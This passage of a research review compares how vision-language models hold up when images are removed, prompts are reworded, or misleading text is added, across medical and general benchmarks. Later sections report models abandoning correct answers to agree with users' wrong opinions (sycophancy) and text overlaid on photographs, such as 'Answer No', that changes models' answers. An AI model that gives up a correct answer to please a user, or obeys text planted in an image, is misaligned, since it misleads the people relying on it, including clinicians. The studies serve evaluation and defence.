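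Telling the model that the image is missing also changes its accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a harder edition of MMMU, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when asked to guess. That may be right, but the new prompt also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, and a model told that the image is missing might just be more cautious. Designers often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess, and under either explanation this probably misses some. MMMU-Pro's designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer, yet the three models with published counts got 45–50% right without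 images.

Adding an "unknown" option to the yes/no questions does not reliably help either. When Lan and colleagues did this and removed the image, six of the seven models never chose "unknown", and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. When the researchers instead mixed heavy noise into the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 did so 78% of the time, though neither had chosen it when there was no image.

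Gu and colleagues got a related result when they replaced one wrong option in each of the 175 questions with "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, apparently because the model treated "Unknown" as one more option to rule out. But o3's accuracy fell slightly.

### Do the more accurate models keep more?

Of the models compared without the image, GPT-4o kept the largest share of its accuracy on JAMA but the smallest on NEJM, so its ranking depends on which benchmark is used.

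Correcting the NEJM scores for chance lowers DeepSeek-VL2's retained share from 76% to about 40%, and GPT-4o's from 56% to 37%. The two least accurate models then have the lowest shares, as the second hypothesis predicts. Both results are weak evidence, however, because GPT-4o often refused and DeepSeek-VL2 was not far above chance even with the images. The other four models kept 75–83% after the correction, and o4-mini, the least accurate of the four, kept the most.

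The counts that Asadi and colleagues published for three of their models allow a cleaner comparison. The table converts them to percentages. The last column subtracts the chance score, which is 20% for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine) and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | With | Without | Retained | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
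| | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on all three benchmarks, but it kept the smallest share of its accuracy on each when the images were removed. On MMMU-Pro, ranking the models by the share they kept exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its low share, because it also got the fewest questions right without images. It may have refused more often or reasoned differently when the image was missing, but these counts provide no evidence that its higher accuracy came from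 better guessing.

The counts also conflict with Asadi and colleagues' claim in the same study that every model's accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. If that were true, every retained share would be above 50%, but Gemini 3 Pro's is below 50% on two of the three benchmarks. If these counts are the ones behind the published averages, Gemini 3 Pro would have to keep about 90% of its accuracy on the other three benchmarks to reach an average of 70%. The counts may have come from a different run, but either way, the average of 70–80% is a poor guide to the strongest model's performance on these three benchmarks.

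The free-form results need more care because the ratio can create a pattern by itself. If every model drops to the same score without images, the model that was most accurate with them must have the lowest retained share. Averaged over the four sets of harder questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 51% with images and 6% without, while InternVL3.5-8B scored 25% and 7%. Their retained shares are therefore 12% and 27%, though they did about equally badly without images.

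Subtracting one score from the other doesn't avoid this. Qwen3.5-9B lost 45 points on average and Phi-4 Multimodal lost 16, largely because Qwen3.5-9B started from a higher score. It's also unclear whether a large loss is a good or a bad sign. Gu and colleagues combine their tests into a robustness score that counts a larger drop on JAMA and NEJM as fragility. For the 175 questions that need the image, it also counts extra accuracy without the image as fragility. Both choices are understandable, but they push a model's score in opposite directions for the same behavior. A model that refused every question without an image would do badly on the JAMA and NEJM part and well on the 175 questions.

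Some evidence favors the second hypothesis. Madaan and colleagues compared their three models and concluded that larger models often become better at using the image alone or the text alone. On MMMU, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 42% normally and 35% with the wrong image, while the 34-billion-parameter model scored 49% and 42%. The share of accuracy kept with the wrong image therefore barely changes, from 83% to 86%, but it rises from about 59% to 70% after subtracting each model's own random baseline. On AI2D, the baseline-adjusted share rises from about 65% to 69%.

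Those models differed in their underlying language models as well as in size, and the one with 13 billion parameters was less accurate on MMMU than the one with 8 billion. The larger model's advantage might therefore come from a language model that had learned more facts rather than from size. Factual knowledge helps on a test like MMMU, and having more of it would raise accuracy both with and without the image.

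Madaan and colleagues compared four models of similar size but different age and found the opposite pattern on MMMU-Pro. The two older models scored 24% and 20% normally, and the two newer Qwen models scored 34% and 32%. With the wrong image, all four scored between 15% and 19%. The newer models' gain came mostly from questions on which the right image mattered, and their retained shares were lower. These four models and the three in Asadi and colleagues' counts are too few to show that the pattern generally reverses, but they do show that higher accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't always come with more guessing from text.

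### Equal scores can hide different answers

The second hypothesis is about unchanged answers, but the accuracies with and without images only set limits on how many there were. On JAMA, GPT-5's unchanged-answer rate was between 69.5% and about 96%, and GPT-4o's was between about 39% and 99%.

GPT-5's minimum unchanged-answer rate is higher because a model that is very accurate both with and without the image must often choose the same correct option both times. More accurate models could therefore have higher unchanged-answer rates on JAMA merely because the patient's description is sufficient and they understand it better. On MMMU-Pro, the rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 64% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 18% to 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the accuracy totals which model changed its answers more.

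Swapping the image is more informative, because it changes the correct answer. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini, but rose from 36.7% to 41.7% for GPT-4o. The researchers interpret the large drops as evidence that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers and could not adapt when the image changed, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

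The same figures are evidence that the leading models did use the images. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question and be right on at most one, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have changed from one correct answer to the other on at least 35% of the questions. The minimum is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's accuracies add up to only 78%, so its small change in accuracy is compatible with ignoring the images. These minimums rise with accuracy, so we can't use them to rank the models by how much they use the images, but they do show why the size of the drop is misleading. GPT-4o looks the most stable here mainly because it was seldom right to begin with.

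A model may also use an image without using the part that the question is about. Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each POPE photograph, and the seven models still scored 76–81%. They then selected questions about objects that were in the photograph and blacked out only the object. The models still answered yes 67–94% of the time. The black shape of a baseball glove on a player's hand is fairly good evidence of a glove, so answering yes isn't necessarily a mistake in reasoning. When the researchers covered the whole rectangle around the object, hiding its outline too, the models answered yes 44–84% of the time.

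When the object was replaced with something else, the correct answer became "no", but the models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. This suggests that they were inferring the object from the rest of the scene. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest model, made this mistake most often. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model made it 27% of the time, compared with 34% and 35% for the two larger ones. The smallest model also changed its answer most often when a black rectangle covered the object. The larger Qwen models were slightly more accurate on the unedited photographs, so this is weak evidence that higher accuracy can go with less sensitivity to changes in the image.

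Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models assigned to "yes" and "no" before answering. Covering or replacing the object weakened the models' preference for "yes", but often did not reverse it. Counting how many answers change can therefore miss a considerable loss of confidence.

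## Experiments that reword the question or add irrelevant text

Unlike a false report, a synonym in the question or an old report about the patient's knee gives a model no reason to change its answer. Researchers often call all three "textual perturbations", but a model that is easily misled by false reports can still cope well with harmless changes. Restrepo and colleagues observed that the most accurate models were often the most vulnerable to swapped reports, but found nearly the opposite when they added old reports or reworded the prompt.

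### Old reports about other body parts

The researchers used GPT-5 to write up to five earlier reports for each patient, dated 3 to 12 months before the current one. These covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray. The models received them before the current chest X-ray and its text, then did the same task as in the swapped-report experiment.

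Accuracies and flip rates in the table are percentages. Each flip rate is the model's highest negative flip rate. Kappa measures how well a model's answers agree across four versions of the prompt. A dash marks a value that Restrepo and colleagues show only in a chart.

| Model | No old reports | With old reports | Flip rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 85 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 84 | 2.8 | 0.95 |
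| MedGemma 1.5 | 85 | 71 | 18.8 | – |
| MedGemma | 84 | 80 | – | 0.67 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79 | 66 | 18.1 | 0.23 |
| Janus-Pro | 70 | 53 | 21.1 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2-VL | – | – | under 10 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 | – | – | under 10 | 0.28 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate models and flipped least when given old reports, although swapped reports had flipped 62% and 66% of their correct answers. Janus-Pro flipped least with swapped reports and most with old ones. The published flip rate is again slightly too low, because the fall in accuracy implies a rate of at least 24%.

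Accuracy isn't the whole explanation. MedGemma 1.5 started within a point of GPT-5, yet it flipped almost as often as Janus-Pro.

The old reports were also somewhat relevant. GPT-5 was instructed to make them normal when the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa, so the previous chest X-ray contradicted the current one. This makes the steadiness of the two leading models more impressive.

The models may not have relied on the X-ray, because the current text was still in the prompt and GPT-5 had scored 83% from such text alone. A model that identified which text belonged to the current X-ray and followed it would disregard the old reports but accept a swapped one, so both results could come from reading the text well.

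How the prompt introduces irrelevant text can matter as much as the text itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added random Wikipedia sentences to yes/no questions from four general benchmarks. When they simply appended the sentence, Qwen2-VL-7B changed fewer answers than the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B on all four. On MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, the larger model changed 4.3% and the smaller one 20.5%. When they introduced the same sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image", the larger model changed more answers than the smaller one on all four benchmarks, including 42.0% against 33.4% on MME.

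The larger model was the more accurate of the two, and a single line in the prompt determined whether it changed its answers more or less often than the smaller one. A plausible explanation is that the larger model paid more attention to the claim that the sentence might be relevant. InternVL3-8B was at least as accurate but changed only 7.9% of its answers on MME with the caption line, so the finding doesn't apply to accurate models in general.

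### Different prompts for the same task

Restrepo and colleagues also gave each model four prompts that asked for the same judgment: a plain question, a role-play instruction, a formal radiology request and a checklist to fill in. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

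A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If a model answers "abnormal" half the time, chance agreement is 50%. GPT-5's kappa of 0.95 would then mean that two prompts produced the same answer in about 97% of cases, and Janus-Pro's 0.24 would mean 62%.

Those values are for prompts that included old reports. With the prompts from the swapped-report experiment, kappa was 0.75 for GPT-5, 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.05 for Janus-Pro. Qwen2-VL was the most consistent, at 0.80, but it had scored only 50% from the X-rays alone, so its consistency is very unlikely to have come from reading them.

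The prompts differed in format as well as wording, so some of the weaker models' inconsistency may come from difficulty handling a checklist rather than uncertainty about the diagnosis.

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models with a larger set of prompts, 61 in all, and found that the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro varied more than that of open models. This seems to contradict the previous result, but these two weren't the most accurate models in the study. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o scored 53.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51.5% on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are meant to require the image, while the open model InternVL2.5-38B scored 68.5%.

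Many of the 61 prompts also changed the task. One was an instruction to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, and it cut the average accuracy of the two commercial models by about half. A model that follows this instruction well looks fragile by this measure.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) overlaid short phrases such as "Answer No" on photographs. At least one phrase changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of the images, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models scored about 82% on the unaltered benchmark, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

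Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports this for four systems that answer questions about microscope slides. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on the systems' accuracy but changed 8–23% of their answers. SlideChat, whose answers changed least, was also one whose accuracy did not measurably fall when the researchers removed the slide.

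### Consistent answers that don't depend on the image

SlideChat and Qwen2-VL suggest that a model can be steady because it makes little use of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, tested this question by question. They asked each yes/no question about a chest X-ray in several wordings, and then once more without the X-ray. This sorts the questions into four groups:

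- **Ideal:** the answer survives rewording but changes without the X-ray.
- **Fragile:** the answer changes under rewording and also without the X-ray.
- **Dangerous:** the answer survives both rewording and removal of the X-ray.
- **Worst:** the answer changes under rewording but is the same without the X-ray.

The experiment covered five configurations of two medical models, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad. Two were the original models, and the other three had extra training to make their answers consistent across wordings. There were 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR and 861 from the Spanish collection PadChest, but only 78 and 732 of these were usable for LLaVA-Rad.

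Across the ten combinations of configuration and collection, the paraphrase flip rate correlated at −0.89 with the share of dangerous answers. So the configurations that changed their answers least when questions were reworded tended to give the most answers that stayed the same without the X-ray.

Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because dangerous answers are consistent by definition. A configuration that flips on 80% of questions can therefore have at most 20% dangerous answers. The unchanged-answer rate has no such limit, since it includes the answers in the "worst" group. Its correlation with the flip rate, calculated from the published counts, is still about −0.83, but it weakens to about −0.49 without the two original models' PadChest results.

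The next table gives the PadChest results in percent. The last column is calculated from the study's counts and does not appear in the study itself. On a yes/no question, a model that changes its answer when the X-ray is removed must be right in exactly one of the two cases, so the number of answers that would have been right without the X-ray can be calculated from the errors made with it.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Paraphrase flip rate | Dangerous | Unchanged-answer rate | Implied text-only accuracy |
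|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.3 | 81.7 | 9.1 | 42.9 | 98 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers trained | 71.7 | 43.6 | 53.8 | 71.8 | 98 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | 41.5 | 23.8 | 60.7 | 78.5 | 62 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.6 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 82 |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 61.7 | 25.4 | 44.7 | 64.9 | 96 |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest accuracy and almost never flipped, but 98.5% of its answers were both consistent and unchanged when the X-ray was removed. The correct answer to 81% of the PadChest questions is "yes", so a program that always answered yes would have been about as accurate. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan left out LLaVA-Rad's main PadChest results because of its bias toward yes.

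Across the five configurations, the correlation between accuracy and the unchanged-answer rate is about 0.67. This is weak evidence that more accurate models more often give the same answer without the image. With only five points, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.98, and excluding the original LLaVA-Rad lowers the correlation to about 0.30. The five configurations also come from only two base models.

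A more serious problem is that models could score higher on the PadChest questions by ignoring the X-ray. MedGemma-4B would have scored about 98% without the X-rays, more than twice what it scored with them. Always answering yes would give only 81%, so the wording must have revealed most of the "no" answers too. When a model's text-only answers are nearly all correct, almost every change that the X-ray causes is an error, so the model's accuracy with the X-ray will be close to its unchanged-answer rate. This happened in the three configurations with text-only accuracies of 96–98%.

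The same problem explains why answers in the "ideal" group were right only 0–26% of the time. Relying on the image did not help here, because the models read it badly and the wording revealed the answer.

The MIMIC-CXR questions are more informative because about half of the correct answers are "yes". Consistency training on all layers cut MedGemma-4B's flip rate from 42.9% to 4.1% and raised its unchanged-answer rate from 55% to 81%. The training rewarded matching answers to differently worded questions, but not using the X-ray. A model can satisfy that goal perfectly by ignoring the X-ray, so this result is unsurprising.

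But the same training lowered both LLaVA-Rad's flip rate, from 31% to 22%, and its unchanged-answer rate, from 79% to 68%. These changes are uncertain because there were only 78 questions, but they suggest that a model can become more consistent without relying less on the image.

The researchers also checked whether the dangerous answers occurred only because the image was missing. When they substituted another patient's X-ray, 78–97% of these answers stayed the same. The models also tended to be confident in them, so a hospital that sent only uncertain answers to a doctor would leave most of the dangerous ones unreviewed. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that a yes/no answer can be wrong, confident and highly repeatable.

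An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Removing the X-ray shifted LLaVA-Rad's probabilities for yes and no on nearly all PadChest questions, usually without changing which was higher. The original MedGemma-4B kept the same answer on 55% of MIMIC-CXR questions, close to the 50% expected if it guessed once the X-ray was removed.

### Two sizes of MedGemma

*PSF-Med* compares two versions of MedGemma, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. On 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present, the larger model had a paraphrase flip rate of 9.4%, compared with 18.2% for the smaller. When a blank image replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer 85.0% of the time and the smaller one 66.4%. Substituting another patient's X-ray changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller one's.

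On the questions with verified answers, the larger model scored 74.8% and the smaller one 71.2%. The larger model was also steadier when questions were reworded, but its answers depended less on the image. This supports the hypothesis about unchanged answers, though only with two models from one family.

The main results in the same study reverse the order. The smaller model scored 88.3% on MIMIC-CXR and flipped on 6.7% of rewordings, while the larger one scored 76.7% and flipped on 10.6%. Part of the difference comes from how each table counts flips. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that if one of four rewordings changes the answer, the question counts as 100% in a question-level flip rate but only 25% in a pair-level one.

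The counting method can't be the full explanation. If every question has the same number of rewordings, a pair-level rate can't exceed the question-level rate on the same questions, but the larger model's pair-level rate was higher. The two comparisons probably used different questions or rewordings, so it is unclear which model is more accurate or steadier overall.

A third model, CheXagent, flipped its answers most often, on 28.1% of questions, yet it kept more of its answers without the X-ray than the smaller MedGemma did. Its results therefore don't fit a simple trade-off between consistency and image use.

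Sadanandan and Behzadan also reduced flips and text reliance together. They found an internal feature of MedGemma-4B that was active when a question used formal phrasing, such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly?", and mostly inactive for casual phrasing, such as "Does this show a big heart?" The model was more likely to answer "no" when the feature was active. Switching it off reduced the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%. The unchanged-answer rate fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, a small gain in image use, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

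### Stable answers are more often right

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that steady answers were considerably more accurate than others on NaturalBench, which, like VQA v2, pairs each question with two photographs that have different correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the questions correctly. The finding suggests that steadiness doesn't usually come from ignoring the image, because steady answers would then be no more accurate than others on questions that require it.

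The model gave the same answer under every rewording for 67% of the questions, and it got 85% of these right. That implies an accuracy of about 66% on the rest. On the 43% of questions where the answer also stayed the same after translation into other languages and small changes to the photograph, accuracy was 91%.

This is compatible with the chest X-ray results, because Rosenfeld and colleagues compared different questions for one model, while Sadanandan and Behzadan mostly compared different models and versions. A model may be most reliable on the questions where it is steadiest, even if another model is steadier on every question because it habitually answers yes. It also matters whether that habit raises a model's score on the test, which it doesn't on NaturalBench.

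Confidence probably links stability to accuracy within a model. Wang and colleagues measured a model's preference for yes over no as a margin, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Irrelevant text changed this margin in a fairly regular way:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the object questions in POPE, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, so the text shrank the model's margins and shifted them toward "no". A "yes" would stay "yes" only if its original margin was above 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 87%. In all the models, less confident answers flipped more often, and they are also more likely to be wrong.

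Some of the X-ray evidence supports the same conclusion. On 200 PadChest questions, the abnormal region that radiologists had marked received 8.4% of MedGemma-4B's visual attention when its answer flipped and 14.2% when its answer was stable. However, attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

These results don't mean a more accurate model will be steadier. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) made small changes to images rather than text, and found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no steadier.

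### The same brain scans with the diagnoses reversed

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a harder task. The models received brain scans from 90 patients and had to decide whether each patient had a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, or a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere. They could also answer "unsure". The correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination of the tumors rather than radiology reports.

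The researchers listed the two possible diagnoses in the opposite order in one test and reworded the prompt in another. The table gives accuracy and the share of answers that changed, whether right or wrong, in percent. Each patient had two types of scan, one taken with a contrast agent (T1CE) and one without (T2).

| Model | T1CE accuracy | Order reversed | Reworded | T2 accuracy | Order reversed | Reworded |
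|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 63.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 52.2 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.6 | 59.1 | 19.3 | 47.8 | 67.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 45.6 | 16.7 | 5.6 |

On the contrast scans, the two most accurate models were also the most stable under both changes. The gap is clearer among diagnoses that were correct at baseline. Reversing the order changed 1 of GPT-5.4's 65 correct answers, 3 of Gemini's 72, 10 of Qwen's 54 and 25 of MedGemma's 56. The pattern is less consistent on the T2 scans, where Qwen was the least accurate model but changed the fewest answers when the prompt was reworded.

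The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 100 patients from another collection, this time asking whether a brain tumor was high-grade or low-grade. Qwen was now more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the contrast scans (73% against 51%), but it changed more answers when the order of the options was reversed (6% against 3%). It was also more accurate and changed more answers on the T2 scans. GPT-5.4 therefore changed fewer answers than Qwen on both tasks when the order was reversed, whether or not it was more accurate. However, its 51% accuracy on the contrast scans is close to the 50% it would get by giving every patient the same diagnosis, in which case it would never change an answer.

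In a final test, the researchers removed every image slice that showed the tumor or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist who reviewed 30 of the reduced scans answered "unsure" for all of them. On the contrast scans, GPT-5.4 still made a diagnosis for 27% of patients and Qwen for 31%. Gemini, the most accurate model and one of the steadiest, did so for 59%.

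## Comparisons across models: do the more accurate ones flip more?

The first hypothesis is that more accurate models flip more often under misleading text. Restrepo and colleagues' results with swapped reports seem to support it, but they published flip rates for only six models, and the apparent link depends heavily on the least accurate one. Other researchers have given the same misleading text to as many as 24 models, and in most of these comparisons the more accurate models flipped less often. The main exception is text that describes a wrong option without naming it, which often harmed larger models more.

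### Eleven models and four rounds of persuasion

Zhang and colleagues measured each model's baseline accuracy on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs. They then tried to persuade each model to change its answers to the 920 questions that all eleven models had answered correctly, continuing for four rounds or until the model changed its answer. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns are shares of the 920 questions, averaged over the four styles of persuasion.

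| Model | Baseline accuracy | Still correct after one round | Still correct after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 91.8 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 89.1 | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.7 | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3 | 64.4 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 27.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.7 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
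| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 79.3 | 49.6 | 35.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 75.6 | 42.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.9 | 16.3 | 12.0 |

A single round of false text overturned about 48% of the correct answers on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model with high baseline accuracy doesn't necessarily resist false text. Their example is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had the fifth-highest baseline accuracy of the seven open models but kept the fewest correct answers.

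Across all eleven models, however, accuracy and resistance do tend to rise together. A rank correlation measures this by comparing the models' order on two quantities:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's rank by baseline accuracy and its rank by flip rate after four rounds. For the eleven models, the values of d² sum to 354 and the rank correlation is −0.61, so the more accurate models generally flipped less. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.9 to 0.

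The correlation comes largely from the three least accurate models. Among the eight that scored at least 86%, it is only −0.26. Baseline accuracy therefore helps identify weak models that are easily misled, but it does not reliably predict which of the better models will resist misleading text. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same baseline accuracy, but GPT-4o kept three times as many of its answers.

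Those two models also had opposite weaknesses. After one round, GPT-4o kept 79.6% of its answers against a reasoned argument but 26.4% against plain repetition. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 10.5% against the argument and 59.3% against repetition. Across all eleven models, the more accurate ones tended to flip less, with a correlation between accuracy and flipping of −0.79 for repetition and −0.41 for argument.

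Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the false text best, but it also wrote that text. Excluding this model weakens the overall correlation to −0.52. Lucky guesses are a smaller concern. If GPT-4o-mini guessed evenly among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 12% of its correct answers would be luck, but it gave up 88% of its correct answers when shown the false text.

Comparisons between versions of the same model are clearer evidence against the hypothesis. In all five families, the larger or more capable version was both more accurate and harder to persuade, but the gain in resistance varied greatly. LLaVA-OneVision's larger version was ten points more accurate than the smaller one, but the share of answers it kept was only one point higher.

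### Descriptions that favor a wrong option

Le and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in total. The larger model was more accurate in all twelve with truthful text and in eleven with no added text. But when the text described a wrong option, the larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one in eleven of the twelve.

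Larger models could lose more points simply because they start with more. Dividing the loss by accuracy without added text corrects for this and gives the lowest possible negative flip rate:

minimum flip rate = (accuracy without text − accuracy with misleading text) / accuracy without text

The true rate is higher if the misleading text also corrected some wrong answers. The next table shows the minimum in percent, with the smaller model first in each pair.

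| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | Qwen3-VL, 4B and 8B | InternVL3.5, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 32.6, 54.1 | 32.7, 33.5 | 59.9, 60.1 |
| A-OKVQA (everyday photographs) | 18.5, 22.2 | 11.9, 14.5 | 43.7, 33.9 |
| VCR (scenes with people) | 24.2, 33.0 | 15.7, 22.9 | 41.6, 43.5 |
| Causal-VidQA (videos) | 9.2, 9.4 | 8.3, 9.3 | 25.8, 26.7 |

The larger model still has the higher minimum in eleven of the twelve pairs. Seven of the differences are under three points, too small to mean much with 1,000 questions. The larger model did worse in four of the other five. This is some of the best evidence for the first hypothesis, because the models in each pair are closely related and the correct answers don't come from the misleading text.

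Le and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more likely to use plausible evidence that supports an option. That would explain why better models make better use of truthful descriptions and are also misled by false ones. However, the larger model was still more accurate under misleading text in eight of the twelve pairs, so this isn't a general rule.

Model family mattered more than size. Without added text, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88.7% on ScienceQA and InternVL3.5-4B scored 88.6%. Misleading text lowered these scores to 59.0% and 35.5%. Across all six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and minimum flip rate is 0.71 on ScienceQA, 0.60 on Causal-VidQA, −0.17 on A-OKVQA and −0.31 on VCR. With six models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, and the sign differs between benchmarks, which suggests that accuracy doesn't explain why some families are more fragile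 than others.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B appear in both studies, and both studies drew questions from A-OKVQA. Zhang and colleagues' first round of persuasion flipped 69.7% of the 3B model's correct answers and 35.6% of the 7B model's. Le and colleagues' false descriptions of the picture flipped at least 18.5% for the 3B model and at least 22.2% for the 7B model. The larger model was far better at resisting a user who insisted on a wrong answer, but no better at disregarding a false description.

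The exact questions differed, and Le and colleagues' prompt warned that the description might be inaccurate. Still, the contrast suggests that a larger model that resists insistence may still be swayed by false evidence.

### Wrong opinions about medical images and photographs

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models change their medical answers to match a user's opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. The researchers gave 24 models 2,122 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing disease from medical images, then added a wrong opinion from a patient, a medical student or a doctor. A patient might cite a website, for example, and a student might cite a professor.

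The most accurate models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1, scored about 66% when given no opinion and agreed with the wrong opinion 58–59% of the time. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, scored 33% and agreed 98.8% of the time. Across the 24 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and agreement is −0.57, meaning that more accurate models tended to agree less. The correlation is still −0.41 among the eleven models that scored above 50%, so models that were mostly guessing don't fully explain it.

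Yuan and colleagues counted all questions in these agreement rates, including those the model had got wrong before seeing the opinion, so the rates are not negative flip rates. An inaccurate model will sometimes choose the user's wrong option on its own, which makes it look more sycophantic. But this can't explain the most extreme results. LLaVA-Med must have replaced at least 96% of its correct answers with the user's, while for Gemini 2.0 Flash the share was between 37% and 88%.

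Models with similar accuracy again differed widely in how often they agreed with wrong opinions. Grok-2-Vision, with 55% accuracy, agreed 90% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 57% accuracy, agreed 46% of the time.

*Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (Dang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an older study, reached a similar result with general questions. It tested 17 models and reported that the less accurate ones were misled more often. For a direct statement such as "The true answer is No", the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate is −0.57, after averaging over the study's three difficulty levels. For subtler hints, such as a remark that blue buses are rare in cities, it is −0.38.

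The researchers built the benchmark from questions that misled at least six of the study's twelve open models. This makes the open models look more fragile than the five commercial ones, which weren't used to choose the questions. The selection doesn't seem to have created the correlation for bald statements, though, because that correlation is about the same among the open models alone, at −0.59.

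*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) provides a direct contrast with the swapped-report experiment because both tested GPT-5 and Janus-Pro. The paper asked five models roughly 2,000 questions about photographs, many chosen to be confusing, and added false hints, such as "I see a wolf there" for a picture of a dog. The approximate negative flip rates below, in percent, are the published share of questions that went from right to wrong divided by baseline accuracy.

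| Model | Baseline accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 11 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 | 52 | 25 |
| Janus-Pro | 48 | 48 |

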